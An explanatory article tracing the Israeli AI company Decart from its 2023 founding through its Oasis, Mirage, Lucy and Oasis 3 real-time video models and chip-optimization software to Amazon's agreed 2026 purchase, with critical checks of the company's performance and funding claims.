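# Decart: from its founding in 2023 to its agreed sale to Amazon in 2026

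## The founders and the first year, late 2023 to October 2024

Decart is an Israeli AI company based in Tel Aviv. It writes software that gets more work out of AI chips and builds video models that respond to a user in real time. On 23 November 2026, Amazon announced that it had agreed to buy the chip software and hire Decart's three co-founders, along with their researchers and engineers. Amazon gave no price. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it was about $7.5 billion and that Amazon was not buying Decart's AI models, according to *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn* (Dina, 2026). *Amazon buys Israeli startup Decart AI's tech for estimated 7.5 bln USD* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Israeli media estimated the same sum. The deal still needed regulatory clearance and had not closed as of early December 2026.

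### Some terms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train a model, a computer repeatedly runs examples through it, measures the error and adjusts the parameters. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or draw the next frame of a video. A developer pays for a training run once, but for inference every time somebody uses the model.

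Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI accelerator is a chip designed for that arithmetic. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Google makes a rival called the TPU, and Amazon makes one called Trainium. These chips sit idle much of the time, waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of a chip's peak capacity that a program uses is its utilization, and raising it gets more computing out of the same hardware. Decart's software for raising utilization is now called the Decart Optimization Stack, or DOS. Decart describes it as a layer between the model and the chip that serves both training and inference.

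A world model generates an environment and updates it in response to what a user or a machine does. Decart's first world model was Oasis. When a player pressed a key, it generated the next image of a landscape resembling the game Minecraft, without using a conventional game program.

A valuation is the value of a whole company, worked out from the price investors pay for part of it. An exit is a sale or stock market listing that lets founders and investors turn their shares into money. Until then, the founders' wealth from the company is mostly in shares they have not sold.

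### The founders

Dean Leitersdorf, the chief executive, and Moshe Shalev, the chief product officer, had little in common apart from Unit 8200, the Israeli military intelligence unit where they met. Veterans of the unit have started many of the country's technology companies.

Leitersdorf comes from a well-known business family, and his older brother Yoav founded the venture capital fund YL Ventures. He grew up in Israel, Switzerland and Palo Alto, finished the last two years of high school in one year, and returned to Israel at 17. He then took three degrees in computer science at the Technion, the technological university in Haifa, finishing the doctorate at 23. By his own count, the degrees took five and a half years, and he was a soldier for most of that time. In Ynet's *We could have built a great company to sell to Nvidia*, an interview from late December 2024, he described working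 in his army unit from nine to seven and studying for a few hours before bed. In his busiest semester he took 16 or 17 courses, and he skipped most of the lectures. His thesis won a prize at PODC, the leading conference on distributed computing, which studies how many machines, each holding one part of a problem, can solve it by passing messages. Training a large model across a cluster of chips is a problem of this kind.

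Shalev grew up in an ultra-Orthodox family in Bnei Brak, near Tel Aviv, with seven siblings. He left his yeshiva at 17, moved to Jerusalem, took odd jobs and married at 21. *Inside Decart* (2025), an interview with both men in the Israeli business daily Calcalist, gives the fullest account of his life. According to the interview, he was working in a butcher shop and studying accounting in the evenings when he enlisted at 23, through a programme that brings ultra-Orthodox men into the army's technology units. He told Ynet that a terror attack in Jerusalem had made him think about the military service he had never done. He stayed in 8200 for 13 years and became the right-hand man of its commander, Yossi Sariel, who joined Decart's management in 2026. While still serving, he co-founded StartAch, a nonprofit that builds software for Israeli charities.

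The partnership began in 2021, shortly after that May's fighting in Gaza, when Shalev stopped Leitersdorf in a hallway at their base to ask a professional question. They talked for four hours. Leitersdorf later went to Singapore for postdoctoral research, and a month after he started, OpenAI released ChatGPT. The two decided they could not wait and began recruiting researchers while he was still abroad. They registered the company on 7 September 2023, which is why some accounts date it to September and others to "late 2023". A month later, after the Hamas attack of 7 October, the army called both up for reserve duty, and they served for months.

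Decart is credited with two founders in earlier sources and three in later ones. Decart (2024) named Leitersdorf and Shalev in its press release when it came out of secrecy. Every report on its early funding named the same two, as did the Technion's computer science faculty as late as 10 August 2025, in Technion's *Meet The First AI Unicorn In Israel!* (2025). In August 2026, Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, listed Dean Leitersdorf's younger brother Orian as chief scientist and as a founder from September 2023. Amazon named all three as co-founders in its November 2026 statement, as reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Amazon, Decart'ın yapay zeka optimizasyon teknolojisini satın alıyor*.

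The likeliest explanation is that two men founded the company and Orian joined them later, as Shahaf and Lior (2026) report, without giving a date, in ynet's Hebrew article *"Wow" from Musk and 7.5 billion from Amazon*. The December 2024 interview mentions Orian only as a brother, aged 21 and the youngest doctoral candidate in the Technion's history, and doesn't mention a job at Decart. Judging by what the company and writers covering it published, he began to be called a co-founder some time between August 2025 and August 2026, though he may have worked there earlier. He finished the doctorate and broke Dean's record at 22, according to Contrary Research, though a Sequoia partner had already said in November 2024 that he earned a doctorate at 21.

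Decart had 25 employees in October 2024, all or nearly all in Tel Aviv, with backgrounds similar to the founders'. Shahaf and Lior describe many of the engineers as veterans of 8200 and similar units who specialize in programming close to the hardware. According to Technion, 13 employees besides Dean Leitersdorf went through its excellence programme, which lets selected undergraduates start research early.

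### Selling efficiency

The founders began with no product. "We had a lot of ideas," Shalev told Calcalist, "but nothing made us proud." They first built software that made Nvidia chips more efficient. By December 2023, three months after Decart was registered, the software had brought in a customer worth several million dollars.

The buyers were organizations that train and run models on large clusters. Decart offered them more training or inference from the same chips, and greater reliability. In *Decart’s Dean Leitersdorf on AI-Generated Video Games and Worlds*, a podcast recorded in November 2024 with Sequoia Capital, the company's lead investor, Leitersdorf said that training runs on most rented clusters crashed every few hours. The cause was sometimes as small as dust on a cable between two machines, and no error message identified it. Engineers would restart the run, fail, and remove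 machines at random until it worked, while the idle chips cost money. Decart kept an internal document of about 200 pages on everything that could go wrong. In its press release, the company said its platform made training ten times more efficient, but it gave no baseline.

It is much less clear who the customers were. In August 2025 Calcalist reported that Decart had "quietly licensed" the software to major cloud providers in multimillion-dollar deals, and Contrary Research says the customers also included leading AI laboratories. Neither names a customer from the first year. Amazon says its work with Decart began in 2025, so by its own account it was not one of them.

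Nearly all the revenue figures come from the company. In October 2024 Decart said it had reached "early profitability" within a few months of launching, with paying enterprise customers and "millions in revenue". Ynet reported the millions as fact that December and again in November 2026. Calcalist's *Sequoia-backed Decart raises $21M in Seed funding*, a report on the first funding round, repeated the claims of profit and millions in revenue in almost the same words as the press release and named no source for them. A month later, Calcalist's *Decart raises $25 million, surges to $500 million valuation* placed the company in a wave of startups whose valuations were jumping "even before achieving meaningful revenues". Both descriptions can be true, because a few million dollars is substantial revenue for a company of 25 people but small relative to a valuation of half a billion.

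One indirect check is Leitersdorf's statement to Fortune in August 2025 that Decart had spent less than $10 million of the $153 million it had raised from investors (Garfinkle, 2025, *Decart raises $100 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*). Salaries for a staff that had grown to 60, plus the rent on chips for training video models, would use up $10 million fairly quickly, so if the number is right, customers were paying a good part of the bills. But this number also comes from the chief executive, and Decart, as a private company, published no accounts to check it against.

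### The seed round

Decart operated in secrecy until 31 October 2024, when it announced a $21 million seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. Sequoia Capital, a Californian venture firm and early backer of Google and Nvidia, led the round. Zeev Ventures, the fund of the Israeli-American investor Oren Zeev, also took part. Zeev had supplied Decart's first money, a smaller "pre-seed" investment, in September 2023, according to The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*. The founders had raised the seed money in August 2024 but held back the news until they had something to show with it. They released Oasis on the day of the announcement.

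The round valued Decart at $100 million post-money, which includes the new cash. If all of the $21 million went into new shares, the investors received 21% of the company.

Leitersdorf and Shalev pitched ten funds that summer, and about half offered money. By the founders' account, most of the others believed in the engineering but could not see what the final product would be. The founders did not yet know either. One investor doubted the engineering itself, telling them that Israelis did not know how to train models and that Israel had missed generative AI. The founders hung her photograph in the office hallway, under the name "Sarah", as a reminder to prove her wrong.

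Sequoia Capital explained its investment by comparing Decart to Google. *Partnering with Decart*, which the firm published at the launch, argued that Google had beaten a dozen older search engines partly through its ranking algorithm but perhaps more through cheap computing. In Sequoia's account, rivals bought expensive servers, while Google got more out of ordinary hardware and could afford to offer a faster product. Sequoia argued that Decart had the same kind of advantage in AI. Shaun Maguire, the partner who led the investment, said on the podcast a few weeks later that the company was still a very long way from deserving the comparison.

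### What the efficiency business was for

The founders did not want Decart to remain a supplier of efficiency software. "Everyone told us to keep going in that direction," Shalev told Calcalist in the spring of 2025. He said the money coming in made that tempting, but "it wasn't the big thing." They judged ideas by what a future Wikipedia article would say about the company and the problem it had solved. Leitersdorf told Ynet in December 2024 that "we could have built a great company to sell to Nvidia" or another giant, but that they were building an app for a billion consumers. New employees received that goal in writing. In August 2025, Leitersdorf told Garfinkle that the next thing a billion people installed on their phones had to come from Decart, and that he wanted the company to be worth a trillion dollars.

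In this plan the efficiency software earned money and made the consumer products affordable to run. Contrary Research calls it the "financial engine" of the company's early period. Leitersdorf said that AI video typically cost about $100 an hour to generate and that Decart could do it for 25 cents. At $100 an hour, no company could afford to give a video game away to a million players. In December 2024, SiliconANGLE's *AI world model startup Decart reels in $32M* (2024) described two products, the software for enterprises and the video model, and treated the video model as the main one.

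It is less clear how early the founders settled on this. On the podcast, Leitersdorf said that at the founding they had seen three huge companies they could build: a rival to Nvidia in chips, a new cloud provider to rival Amazon's AWS, or a maker of new consumer experiences. They chose the third, with the chip company "a definitely strong second". The cloud attracted them least, because the existing giants would win by default if every newcomer failed. But according to Calcalist, they started with only a broad wish to do something revolutionary in generative AI, then found the chip software, and then resisted advice to stick with it. Leitersdorf also said there that it took them a year to admit they were not building a "two-year startup". That account suggests the plan took shape during 2024 rather than at the founding.

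On the podcast, Sonya Huang, another Sequoia partner, asked why a startup should not concentrate on the product and leave the lower layers to Nvidia and other large companies, which have thousands of very able people working on them. Leitersdorf conceded that the chips and the clouds would become reliable within a year or two whatever Decart did, and that technical leads do not last. He cited Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions he admired, whose lead had lasted about half a year until Meta released free models that competitors could run. He still favored doing everything in-house, because a company that solved the low-level problems itself could reach the market a year or two before the rest. It would have to use that time to win something more durable, such as a brand or a mass of users.

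## Video models that respond as they run, October 2024 to 2026

Oasis was the product that many of the funds Decart had pitched could not picture. From 31 October 2024, anyone with a web browser could walk around in Oasis, break blocks, place new ones, open chests and eat to recover health. Oasis produced each image by predicting what footage of Minecraft would show next, given the last few images and the keys the player pressed. It had no stored map and no rules written by programmers, both of which an ordinary game uses to draw its images.

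Decart built Oasis with Etched, a startup in Cupertino, California, that was designing a chip called Sohu solely for transformers, a type of neural network. The companies explained the model in a technical post, Decart and Etched's *Oasis* (2024). They also released the code and the 500 million parameters, or weights, of a small version, but did not release the larger version used in the public demo.

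### How Oasis makes a frame

The first part of Oasis is an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. One compresses an image into a much shorter code, and the other rebuilds the image from that code. Oasis makes its predictions on the codes, which reduces the computation and, according to Decart, lets the main network focus on the larger features of the scene.

That main network is a diffusion transformer. A transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, relates each piece of its input to the other pieces. In Oasis, layers that relate the parts of one image to each other alternate with layers that relate the image to earlier ones. Diffusion is the method of generating the image. In training, the developers take a clean example and mix in random noise:

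noisy frame = √a × clean frame + √(1 − a) × noise

Here *a* runs from 1 (no noise) down to about 0 (nothing but noise). The network estimates the noise in the noisy frame, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To generate a new frame, the computer starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise in each of several passes.

Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora applied this to a whole clip at once, with every frame equally noisy. That helps keep the clip consistent, but no frame is ready until all of them are, so a viewer cannot steer it. Oasis had to finish one frame at a time, so it had to process clean past frames and a noisy new one together.

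Decart took the training method for this from *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues, July 2024). The method gives each frame of a training clip its own random noise level. *Diffusion Forcing* describes noise as a partial mask: a frame without noise is fully visible, and a frame of pure noise is fully hidden. A network trained on every mix of noise levels can fill in a hidden frame from visible or partly visible ones.

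The system runs in a loop, generating one frame at a time. *Open-Oasis*, May-Haps's adaptation of the released code to another game, keeps the past frames at a low noise level, starts the next frame as pure noise and removes that noise in ten passes, using the past frames and the player's action. In Oasis itself, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *No Game Engine Required*, the autoencoder then decodes the result into an image. The new frame joins the past frames, and the loop repeats.

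### The time budget

At 20 frames a second, the loop has 50 milliseconds to produce each frame. Decart reported 47 milliseconds on Nvidia's H100 chips, for a picture 360 pixels high. That would have been too slow for 24 frames a second, the usual rate for cinema, which allows about 42 milliseconds a frame. If the demo used ten passes a frame, as the adapted code does, each pass had less than 5 milliseconds.

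The joint post with Etched instead says that the model must produce a frame every 0.04 seconds, and The Decoder (2024) repeated this alongside the rate of 20 frames a second. But a frame every 0.04 seconds is 25 frames a second. Decart's figure of 47 milliseconds is consistent with the lower rate.

According to the same post, comparable video models took 10 to 20 seconds to make one second of video, and Oasis had to be "over 100x faster". By those figures, generating video in real time requires a speed-up of 10 to 20 times. The figure exceeds 100 only if one compares the wait for a whole second of video with the wait for a single Oasis frame, though the latter is the wait that matters to a player.

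Sending a key press to a server and a picture back adds delay but does not lower the frame rate, because the server can compute the next frame while the last one is travelling. The "latency" Decart gives in milliseconds is sometimes only the time to compute one frame, but a user also waits for the key press and the picture to travel.

Decart met the budget with the chip-level programming it was already selling to other companies. It expected Sohu to run the game at up to 4K resolution and serve ten times as many users for the same price and power. Etched's *Oasis* (2024) presented the game as the first model of a research partnership, but Decart's reports on its 2025 video model and the 2026 version of Oasis describe Nvidia hardware.

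### Drift and forgetting

Two problems affect all of Decart's video models. The first is error accumulation, or drift. Developers usually train a next-frame predictor on real footage, so the earlier frames it receives in training are always correct, but in use it receives its own output. A slightly wrong shadow in one frame becomes part of the input for the next, which comes out slightly worse. After some seconds, the input no longer resembles anything in the training data and the picture becomes incoherent.

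Chen and colleagues tested this on recordings of Minecraft and a 3D maze, training the same network in three ways. The two conventional versions broke down quickly, while the Diffusion Forcing version stayed stable for around 1,000 frames, far beyond the length of its training clips. At Oasis's speed that would be 50 seconds. They achieved this stability by labelling the finished past frames as slightly noisy, so that the network would rely on them less.

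The researchers measured the benefit by having a robot arm swap an apple and an orange, which it did successfully 80% of the time. When they put distractions in front of the camera or covered it, and marked those images as noisy, success fell only to 76%. A conventional next-frame model, which had to treat the disturbed images as accurate, succeeded 48% of the time. All of this work used a small network of an older type, and the researchers expected that sharper video would need large transformers. Oasis was an early attempt to produce such video with a large transformer.

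Decart and Etched added what they call dynamic noising. In the first passes over a new frame, the system adds noise to past frames to reduce the influence of their flaws. It reduces this noise in later passes so that fine detail can carry over from one frame to the next. This only partly solved the problem, and Decart admitted that the picture sometimes went hazy before recovering.

The second problem is short memory. Oasis's only record of its world is a window of recent frames. If a player looks at a hill and then turns away long enough for it to drop out of those frames, the model generates a new landscape when the player turns back. A longer window would help, but each extra frame takes computing time out of the 50 milliseconds.

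Decart had no specific remedy for this at launch. The two companies listed memory among the open problems, along with blurriness in the distance and unreliable control of the player's inventory, and expected a larger model and more data to solve most of them.

### What players and testers found

Oasis had its first million unique users in just over three days, according to Verdict, citing the company. Huxiu's *世界模型小天才，套现500亿离场* (2026), a Chinese account of the Amazon deal, gives 72 hours for the first million and adds that the total reached five million within a week. These figures count people who tried a free demo in a browser. They are strong evidence of curiosity, but they don't show how many people came back, so they are weak evidence that people would keep using the product.

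TechSpot compared Oasis to "a low-definition Minecraft with dementia", a rude but accurate description of its memory problem. PC Gamer's *AI-generated Minecraft unveiled, showcasing AI's unlimited ability to copy things but worse* called it a poor, pixelated approximation of Minecraft and pointed to the gap between the demo and Decart's announcement, which had imagined players changing a game by describing what they wanted. The Decoder was kinder, calling Oasis the first game generated by AI in real time that was "playable in any significant way".

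Critics mostly judged Oasis as a game, and it was worse than Minecraft, but admirers were mostly impressed that Decart had shown a transformer could generate video fast enough to play. Others soon did the same. In April 2025 Microsoft released MineWorld, a Minecraft world model with open code. AI Singapore's *Dreaming in Blocks* (2025) reports that MineWorld ran in real time with fewer resources than Oasis by generating parts of each frame in parallel. Microsoft also introduced a measure of how faithfully such a model follows the player's commands, which frame rate does not measure.

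### The round led by Benchmark

Seven weeks after the launch, on 19 December 2024, Decart announced its Series A, the round that normally follows the seed. The Californian venture firm Benchmark led it, and Sequoia and Zeev Ventures invested again. Decart didn't disclose the valuation, but Calcalist's *Decart raises $32M in second funding round in two months* gives an estimate of about $500 million, five times the seed valuation.

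Reports differ on the amount raised. Calcalist's first article on the round, in November, gave $25 million, and Seedtable's database entry *Decart November 2024 Seed Funding Round*, dated 26 November, lists $25 million from Benchmark. The announcement gave $32 million. These are almost certainly the same round at two stages, because Decart put its total funding at $53 million, which is the sum of the $21 million seed and the $32 million, with no separate $25 million round. The extra $7 million may have come from the existing investors, though no published breakdown confirms it.

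### Mirage: restyling a live camera

Decart released its second model, MirageLSD, on 17 July 2025, together with a website called Mirage. LSD stands for Live Stream Diffusion. Users could point a camera at a room, type a style such as "cyberpunk" or "Lego", and see the room in that style as they moved through it.

Mirage takes camera frames as input, whereas Oasis took key presses. According to Decart's technical report, Mirage generates each restyled frame from the last few frames it has generated, the newest camera frame and the user's text, then adds the result to its history. The camera input makes the memory problem much milder, because when the user turns round, the camera supplies the wall that is really there. The restyled version of the wall can still change between one look and the next. Decart said that a longer memory would keep characters and scenes more consistent, and that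 extreme styles sometimes distorted the shapes of objects.

Decart did more to prevent drift than it had with Oasis. It again trained with a separate noise level for each frame. It then trained the model further on histories it had deliberately corrupted with the kinds of flaws the model tended to produce, so that the model learned to generate a clean frame after flawed ones. When the model runs, the system also signals to it that the history is unreliable. Decart calls the method history augmentation and claims that it allows "infinite" video. The design has no built-in limit on length, though no finite test can confirm that the video would stay stable forever. By comparison, a Decart product chart gives limits of 20 seconds for Sora and 8 seconds for Google's Veo 3.

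Decart made the model faster through distillation, training smaller networks to reach in a few passes the result that a larger one reached in many. It said each frame took under 40 milliseconds, which is consistent with its stated rate of 24 frames a second. Press reports described slower performance. ETCentric's *Decart AI’s Mirage Transforms Live-Stream Video in Real Time* quotes Wired as reporting 20 frames a second at 768 by 432 pixels, with a latency of 100 milliseconds, and The Decoder gave the same rate and resolution. The two latencies can both be right if Decart counted only computing time and Wired included more of the round trip, but the two frame rates can't both describe the same service. A latency of 100 milliseconds is short enough for a video filter, though Decart's claim of "zero latency" is an exaggeration.

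Mirage was a consumer product, in line with the founders' plan for an app with a billion users. It was free, and Decart promised phone apps for the following week. According to TBPN Digest's *Decart founder on Mirage* (2025), a summary of Leitersdorf's launch-day interview, the company hoped to earn money from advertising or as a platform. The most likely early source of income was live streamers, whose viewers could tip to change the look of the broadcast.

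### August 2025 and "Israel's first AI unicorn"

Three weeks later, on 7 August 2025, Decart announced a $100 million Series B at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Fortune (2025) lists Sequoia, Benchmark and Zeev Ventures as returning investors and the venture firm Aleph as a new one. The valuation had risen about sixfold in less than eight months, and the main new product from that period was free and had been out for only three weeks. Decart reported revenue only as "millions". Even at $10 million a year, the valuation would have been 310 times revenue, so investors were clearly valuing the company on its prospects.

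Some of the money went to a research centre in San Francisco under Kfir Aberman, formerly of Google and Snap. Calcalist's *From stealth to $3.1 billion in less than a year* reports that Aberman co-created DreamBooth, a well-known method for teaching an image generator to depict a particular person or object.

In Ynet's *The Israeli AI unicorn that wants to replace Netflix, YouTube and TikTok*, Leitersdorf said early investors had seen returns of 1,000 times their money. But the seed investors bought at a valuation of $100 million, so their shares were worth at most 31 times what they had paid, and only on paper. A return of 1,000 times would require a starting valuation of about $3 million or less, so only the small investment before the seed round could conceivably have earned it.

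The same article wrongly calls Decart "Israel's first AI-focused unicorn" (a unicorn is a private company worth at least $1 billion), and the Technion used a similar phrase in a headline that week. AI21 Labs (2023), a Tel Aviv company that develops language models, announced on 30 August 2023 that it had raised money at a valuation of $1.4 billion, eight days before Leitersdorf and Shalev registered Decart. *AI21 Labs riding GenAI wave with $155 million Series C*, published at the time in Calcalist, Israel's main business daily, called the company a unicorn. Any reasonable definition of an AI company includes a developer of language models, so Decart was at most the first Israeli unicorn in real-time video.

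### Lucy: editing instead of restyling

Mirage altered the entire video image, while the Lucy models that followed it can change one part and leave the rest alone. As the video runs, a user can type an instruction or supply a reference image to swap a person for a character, change someone's jacket or remove an object. The Decoder's *Decart's Lucy 2.0 transforms live video in real time using text prompts* covered version 2.0 in late January 2026, and version 2.5 followed in July.

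Version 2.0 again changed how Decart handled drift. Decart had trained Mirage on histories corrupted to imitate the model's mistakes. According to Decart's *Introducing Lucy 2*, the new method gives the model its own imperfect output during training and penalizes it when quality slips, so the mistakes in training are the ones that occur in use. Decart says streams can run for hours without a face changing or the scene decaying.

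A reference image can also cause problems. A shop photograph of a red coat, for example, has different lighting and a different angle from the video, and it becomes a poorer guide as the scene changes. Decart's *Lucy 2.5* describes a remedy called self-anchoring. Shortly after a stream starts, the model takes a snapshot of its own output, which shows the person wearing the coat in the room's light, and uses it as the reference from then on. Decart says that a person can leave the frame and come back in the same coat. The model thus has a small long-term memory of the edit, though not of the room. The obvious risk is that any flaw in the snapshot would carry over into the later video.

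Training such a model requires pairs of videos that are identical except for one edit. Hardly any such pairs exist, so Decart made its own by editing single images, then using other models to apply each edit across a whole video.

For both versions, Decart states 30 frames a second at 1080p, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame. Customers may not always have received that. *Lucy Edit 2.1*, an entry in the AI product directory There's AI For That, lists the intermediate version of April 2026 at 720p, which has fewer than half as many pixels. A directory is a weak source, but this one describes the service on sale, while the launch posts describe the model's best performance.

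By this time the customers were mostly businesses. Decart offered Lucy 2.5 through an API, which lets other companies' software call the model. In its launch post, Decart proposed using the model for virtual fitting rooms, advertisements adapted to each viewer and effects for streamers. MarTech Series' *With Decart’s Lucy 2.5, AI Video Becomes a Precision Engagement Tool* (2026) presented it to marketers. In August 2025 Leitersdorf had told Ynet that Decart would "replace, not integrate with" the existing video platforms, but a year later the company was selling a component for other companies' products.

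### Oasis 3 and the turn to robots

Decart already had a second purpose for Lucy 2.0, which was to produce training data for robots. Robots learn partly from recorded demonstrations, which are slow and expensive to collect. Decart proposed to take one recording of a robot picking up a cup and produce thousands of variants with other cups, tables and lighting, so that the robot would not depend on the look of one setting.

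In June 2026 Decart took Oasis in the same direction. *Introducing Oasis 3* presents the new version as a world model for "physical AI", meaning robots and vehicles, beginning with self-driving cars. Driving software has to learn by acting and seeing what happens, and real roads are a bad place for that because mistakes are dangerous and the most important events, such as a child running after a ball into a snowy street, are rare. Conventional simulators are safe, but experts spend hundreds of hours building each environment, and the result looks like a video game. Oasis 3 instead produces a scene from a sentence of text.

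Decart's developer guide, *Oasis 3 Preview Realtime*, explains how a program interacts with the model. The program first sends a description of the scene. It then sends four pairs of numbers, each with one number for throttle or brake and one for steering, and receives four new frames from each of three cameras facing left, ahead and right. This exchange repeats until the program sends a new description, which clears the context and starts a new scene.

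Decart states a rate of 22 frames a second and a latency under 200 milliseconds. Four frames at that rate last 182 milliseconds, so the driving software can react to what it sees between five and six times a second. *How Decart built Oasis 3, the first API-accessible world model*, a promotional case study by Decart's supplier Weights & Biases, gives a latency below 40 milliseconds for Decart's world models, which contradicts Decart's own figure for Oasis 3.

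The pixel rates below are worked out from the stated figures, assuming the usual widescreen shape for 360p and 1080p.

| Model | Frames per second | Time per frame | Picture | Pixels per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis (2024) | 20 | 50 ms | 360p | 4.6 million | Decart |
| Mirage (2025) | 20 | 50 ms | 768 × 432 | 6.6 million | The Decoder |
| Lucy 2.0 and 2.5 (2026) | 30 | 33 ms | 1080p | 62 million | Decart |
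| Oasis 3 (2026) | 22 | 45 ms | three of 768 × 512 | 26 million | Decart |

The guide includes an example of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. A small driving program steers through Oasis 3, earning reward for moving forward and losing some for turning. Oasis 3 returns only images, whereas a conventional simulator stores the position of every object and can report a collision exactly. A second AI model therefore uses the front camera's image to estimate how close things are, and the episode ends when a collision seems imminent. Because the driving program learns from one model's estimates of scenes generated by another, it could be rewarded for exploiting errors in either.

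Decart's launch post for Oasis 3 doesn't report any test of whether a car trained in the model drives better on a real road, which is what a developer most needs to know. Decart says it works closely with "industry leaders" but names none, and Huxiu notes that the company hasn't disclosed how many customers pay for Oasis or what they spend. Decart also says the model corrects drift as it runs, but the post doesn't describe any lasting memory of places. Highway driving hides this weakness because the same place rarely comes into view twice. A drive around the block that ends where it began would be a harder test.

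Decart still marketed its models for games and entertainment. In July 2026, Decart's *Oasis3 API Onboarding* offered the same model to entertainment companies, with Jurassic Park and Stranger Things as examples of places an audience could walk into. By October, the company's home page, *The Live AI Lab the World Runs On*, listed Oasis for robots, vehicles, factories and drones, and Lucy for shopping, advertising, social media and games.

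### The rivals in late 2026

Decart had been early with playable video, but in simulation for cars and robots it faced much larger companies. Waymo (2026), Google's sister company for self-driving cars, announced its own world model in February, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Waymo's model generates both camera images and lidar readings, the laser distance measurements that its cars use. Oasis 3 generates only camera images, so on its own it can't test all the sensors on a car that depends on lidar. Waymo can also check its simulations against its fleet on the road.

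World Labs, which AMD bought for $8.2 billion, focused more on geometry. Its *Atlas* (2026) introduced a model that generates up to a minute of video at 1440p, sharper than anything Decart offers, and keeps new views consistent in three dimensions with what it has already shown. The model can also output the scene as a 3D object. This approach deals with forgetting much more directly than a window of recent frames does, but a one-minute clip is too short for a driving program that needs to practise for hours. Odyssey, another startup, went beyond simulation with Odyssey-3, which uses one world model as the basis for controlling robots, cars and drones (Popa, 2026, *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base*).

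Nvidia may be Decart's most awkward competitor, since it invested in Decart in May 2026 and supplied both the chips and the open driving data behind Oasis 3. Its researchers worked on the same two problems, which *Lyra 2.0* (Shen, Bahmani and colleagues, 2026) calls "temporal drifting" and "spatial forgetting". To reduce drift, they train the model to correct its own degraded output, much as Decart does. To reduce forgetting, they store the geometry of each frame so that the system can find the relevant earlier views when the camera returns to a place. Decart has not described a comparable way to reduce forgetting in Oasis.

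On 5 November 2026 Nvidia released four models for interactive simulation that anyone can download, each with 16 billion parameters. Joshi (2026) announced them in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*. One predicts video directly from a robot's movements, which is close to Decart's approach. Another works with a conventional simulator, which calculates where everything is and what touches what, while the AI model only makes the result look real. O'Shei (2026), in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*, argues that this second arrangement is far more reliable for testing a robot's control software, because small physical errors in a purely generated video build up from frame to frame.

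O'Shei's argument applies equally to Oasis 3. It is a good argument wherever exact contact matters, as when a robot hand closes on a cup. It is weaker for driving in fog or with a mud-covered camera, where the difficulty is how the scene looks and generated video may be better training data. But a robotics team can now download Nvidia's models and adapt them to its own cameras, while Decart offers Oasis 3 as a hosted service.

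## Software that speeds up AI chips, and the work with Amazon, 2025 to May 2026

The chip software that Decart has sold since 2023 also makes Lucy and Oasis fast enough to respond to a camera or a player in real time. By May 2026 Decart was marketing the software as the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS), for chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

### Why an accelerator is often idle

An AI chip can calculate much faster than it can fetch the numbers it needs from memory. Nvidia's H100, for example, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but its main memory delivers at most 3.35 terabytes a second.

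Take a language model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes (16 bits). It writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For every token, the chip has to read all 16 gigabytes of parameters and do about two operations with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition:

reading: 16 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 4.8 ms

arithmetic: 16 billion operations ÷ 989 trillion per second ≈ 0.016 ms

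Reading from memory takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic. The chip can produce at most 209 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time. Doubling the arithmetic speed without changing the memory would hardly make the chip faster.

Operators get round this mainly by batching, which means reading each parameter once and using it for several requests. With 32 requests, reading still takes 4.8 ms and the arithmetic takes 0.5 ms, so the chip produces 32 tokens in about the time it needed for one. Utilization rises to about 11%. At about 295 requests the two times are equal, and beyond that each extra request slows down all the others. In practice the limit comes sooner, because the chip also has to store and read a separate record of each conversation.

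Storing each parameter in 8 bits halves the reading time to 2.4 ms. The H100 also does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast, so the arithmetic time halves too, and the arithmetic units are idle for the same share of the time as before. The user still gets the answer twice as fast, so a program can become much faster without any rise in utilization.

Engineers usually measure utilization as "model FLOPS utilization", which counts only the operations that the model itself requires:

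utilization = operations the model needs ÷ (time taken × the chip's peak rate)

Utilization is much higher in training, where the chip processes thousands of tokens at once. *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques*, from Lambda, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, puts most large-scale training at 35 to 45% and reports that Lambda's engineers passed 60%. Video models resemble training because each pass over a frame uses the same parameters for every part of the picture. Their delays come more from moving intermediate results to and from main memory, gaps between operations, and messages between chips.

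### Reducing the waiting

An AI model runs on a chip as a series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one step of the model. In the simplest case, a kernel reads its input from main memory, writes the result back and stops, and then the next kernel starts. Suppose one kernel doubles every number in a table and the next adds one to each. The table moves from memory to the processor and back twice. A fused kernel that does both steps moves the table only once each way, which halves the traffic and removes the pause between the two steps.

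Some engineers fuse a whole model into one "megakernel". Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) describes how the Canadian AI company did this for one of its language models. With few requests in a batch, the GPU had spent a surprising share of each step waiting for kernels to start. On a single H100, Cohere's version ran 1.25 to 1.41 times faster than vLLM, a widely used free program for running language models. The gain is worthwhile, but it suggests that good free software leaves less room for improvement than some vendors' figures imply.

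A second method is to overlap the work, so that the chip fetches the next piece of data while it calculates with the current one. The step then takes only as long as the slower activity. This halves the time at best, when both take equally long, and would save almost nothing in the single-user example above. *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?* (2025), from Stanford University's Hazy Research laboratory, applies the method within each of a GPU's many small processors, between those processors, and between GPUs, all in one kernel.

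Numbers in a model can be reduced from the 8 bits described above to 4 bits, but coarser numbers can make the output worse. Engineers limit the damage by keeping sensitive parts of the model at higher precision, or by giving each small block of numbers its own scaling factor. Amazon's newest chip, Trainium3, supports 8-bit and 4-bit formats that use block scaling.

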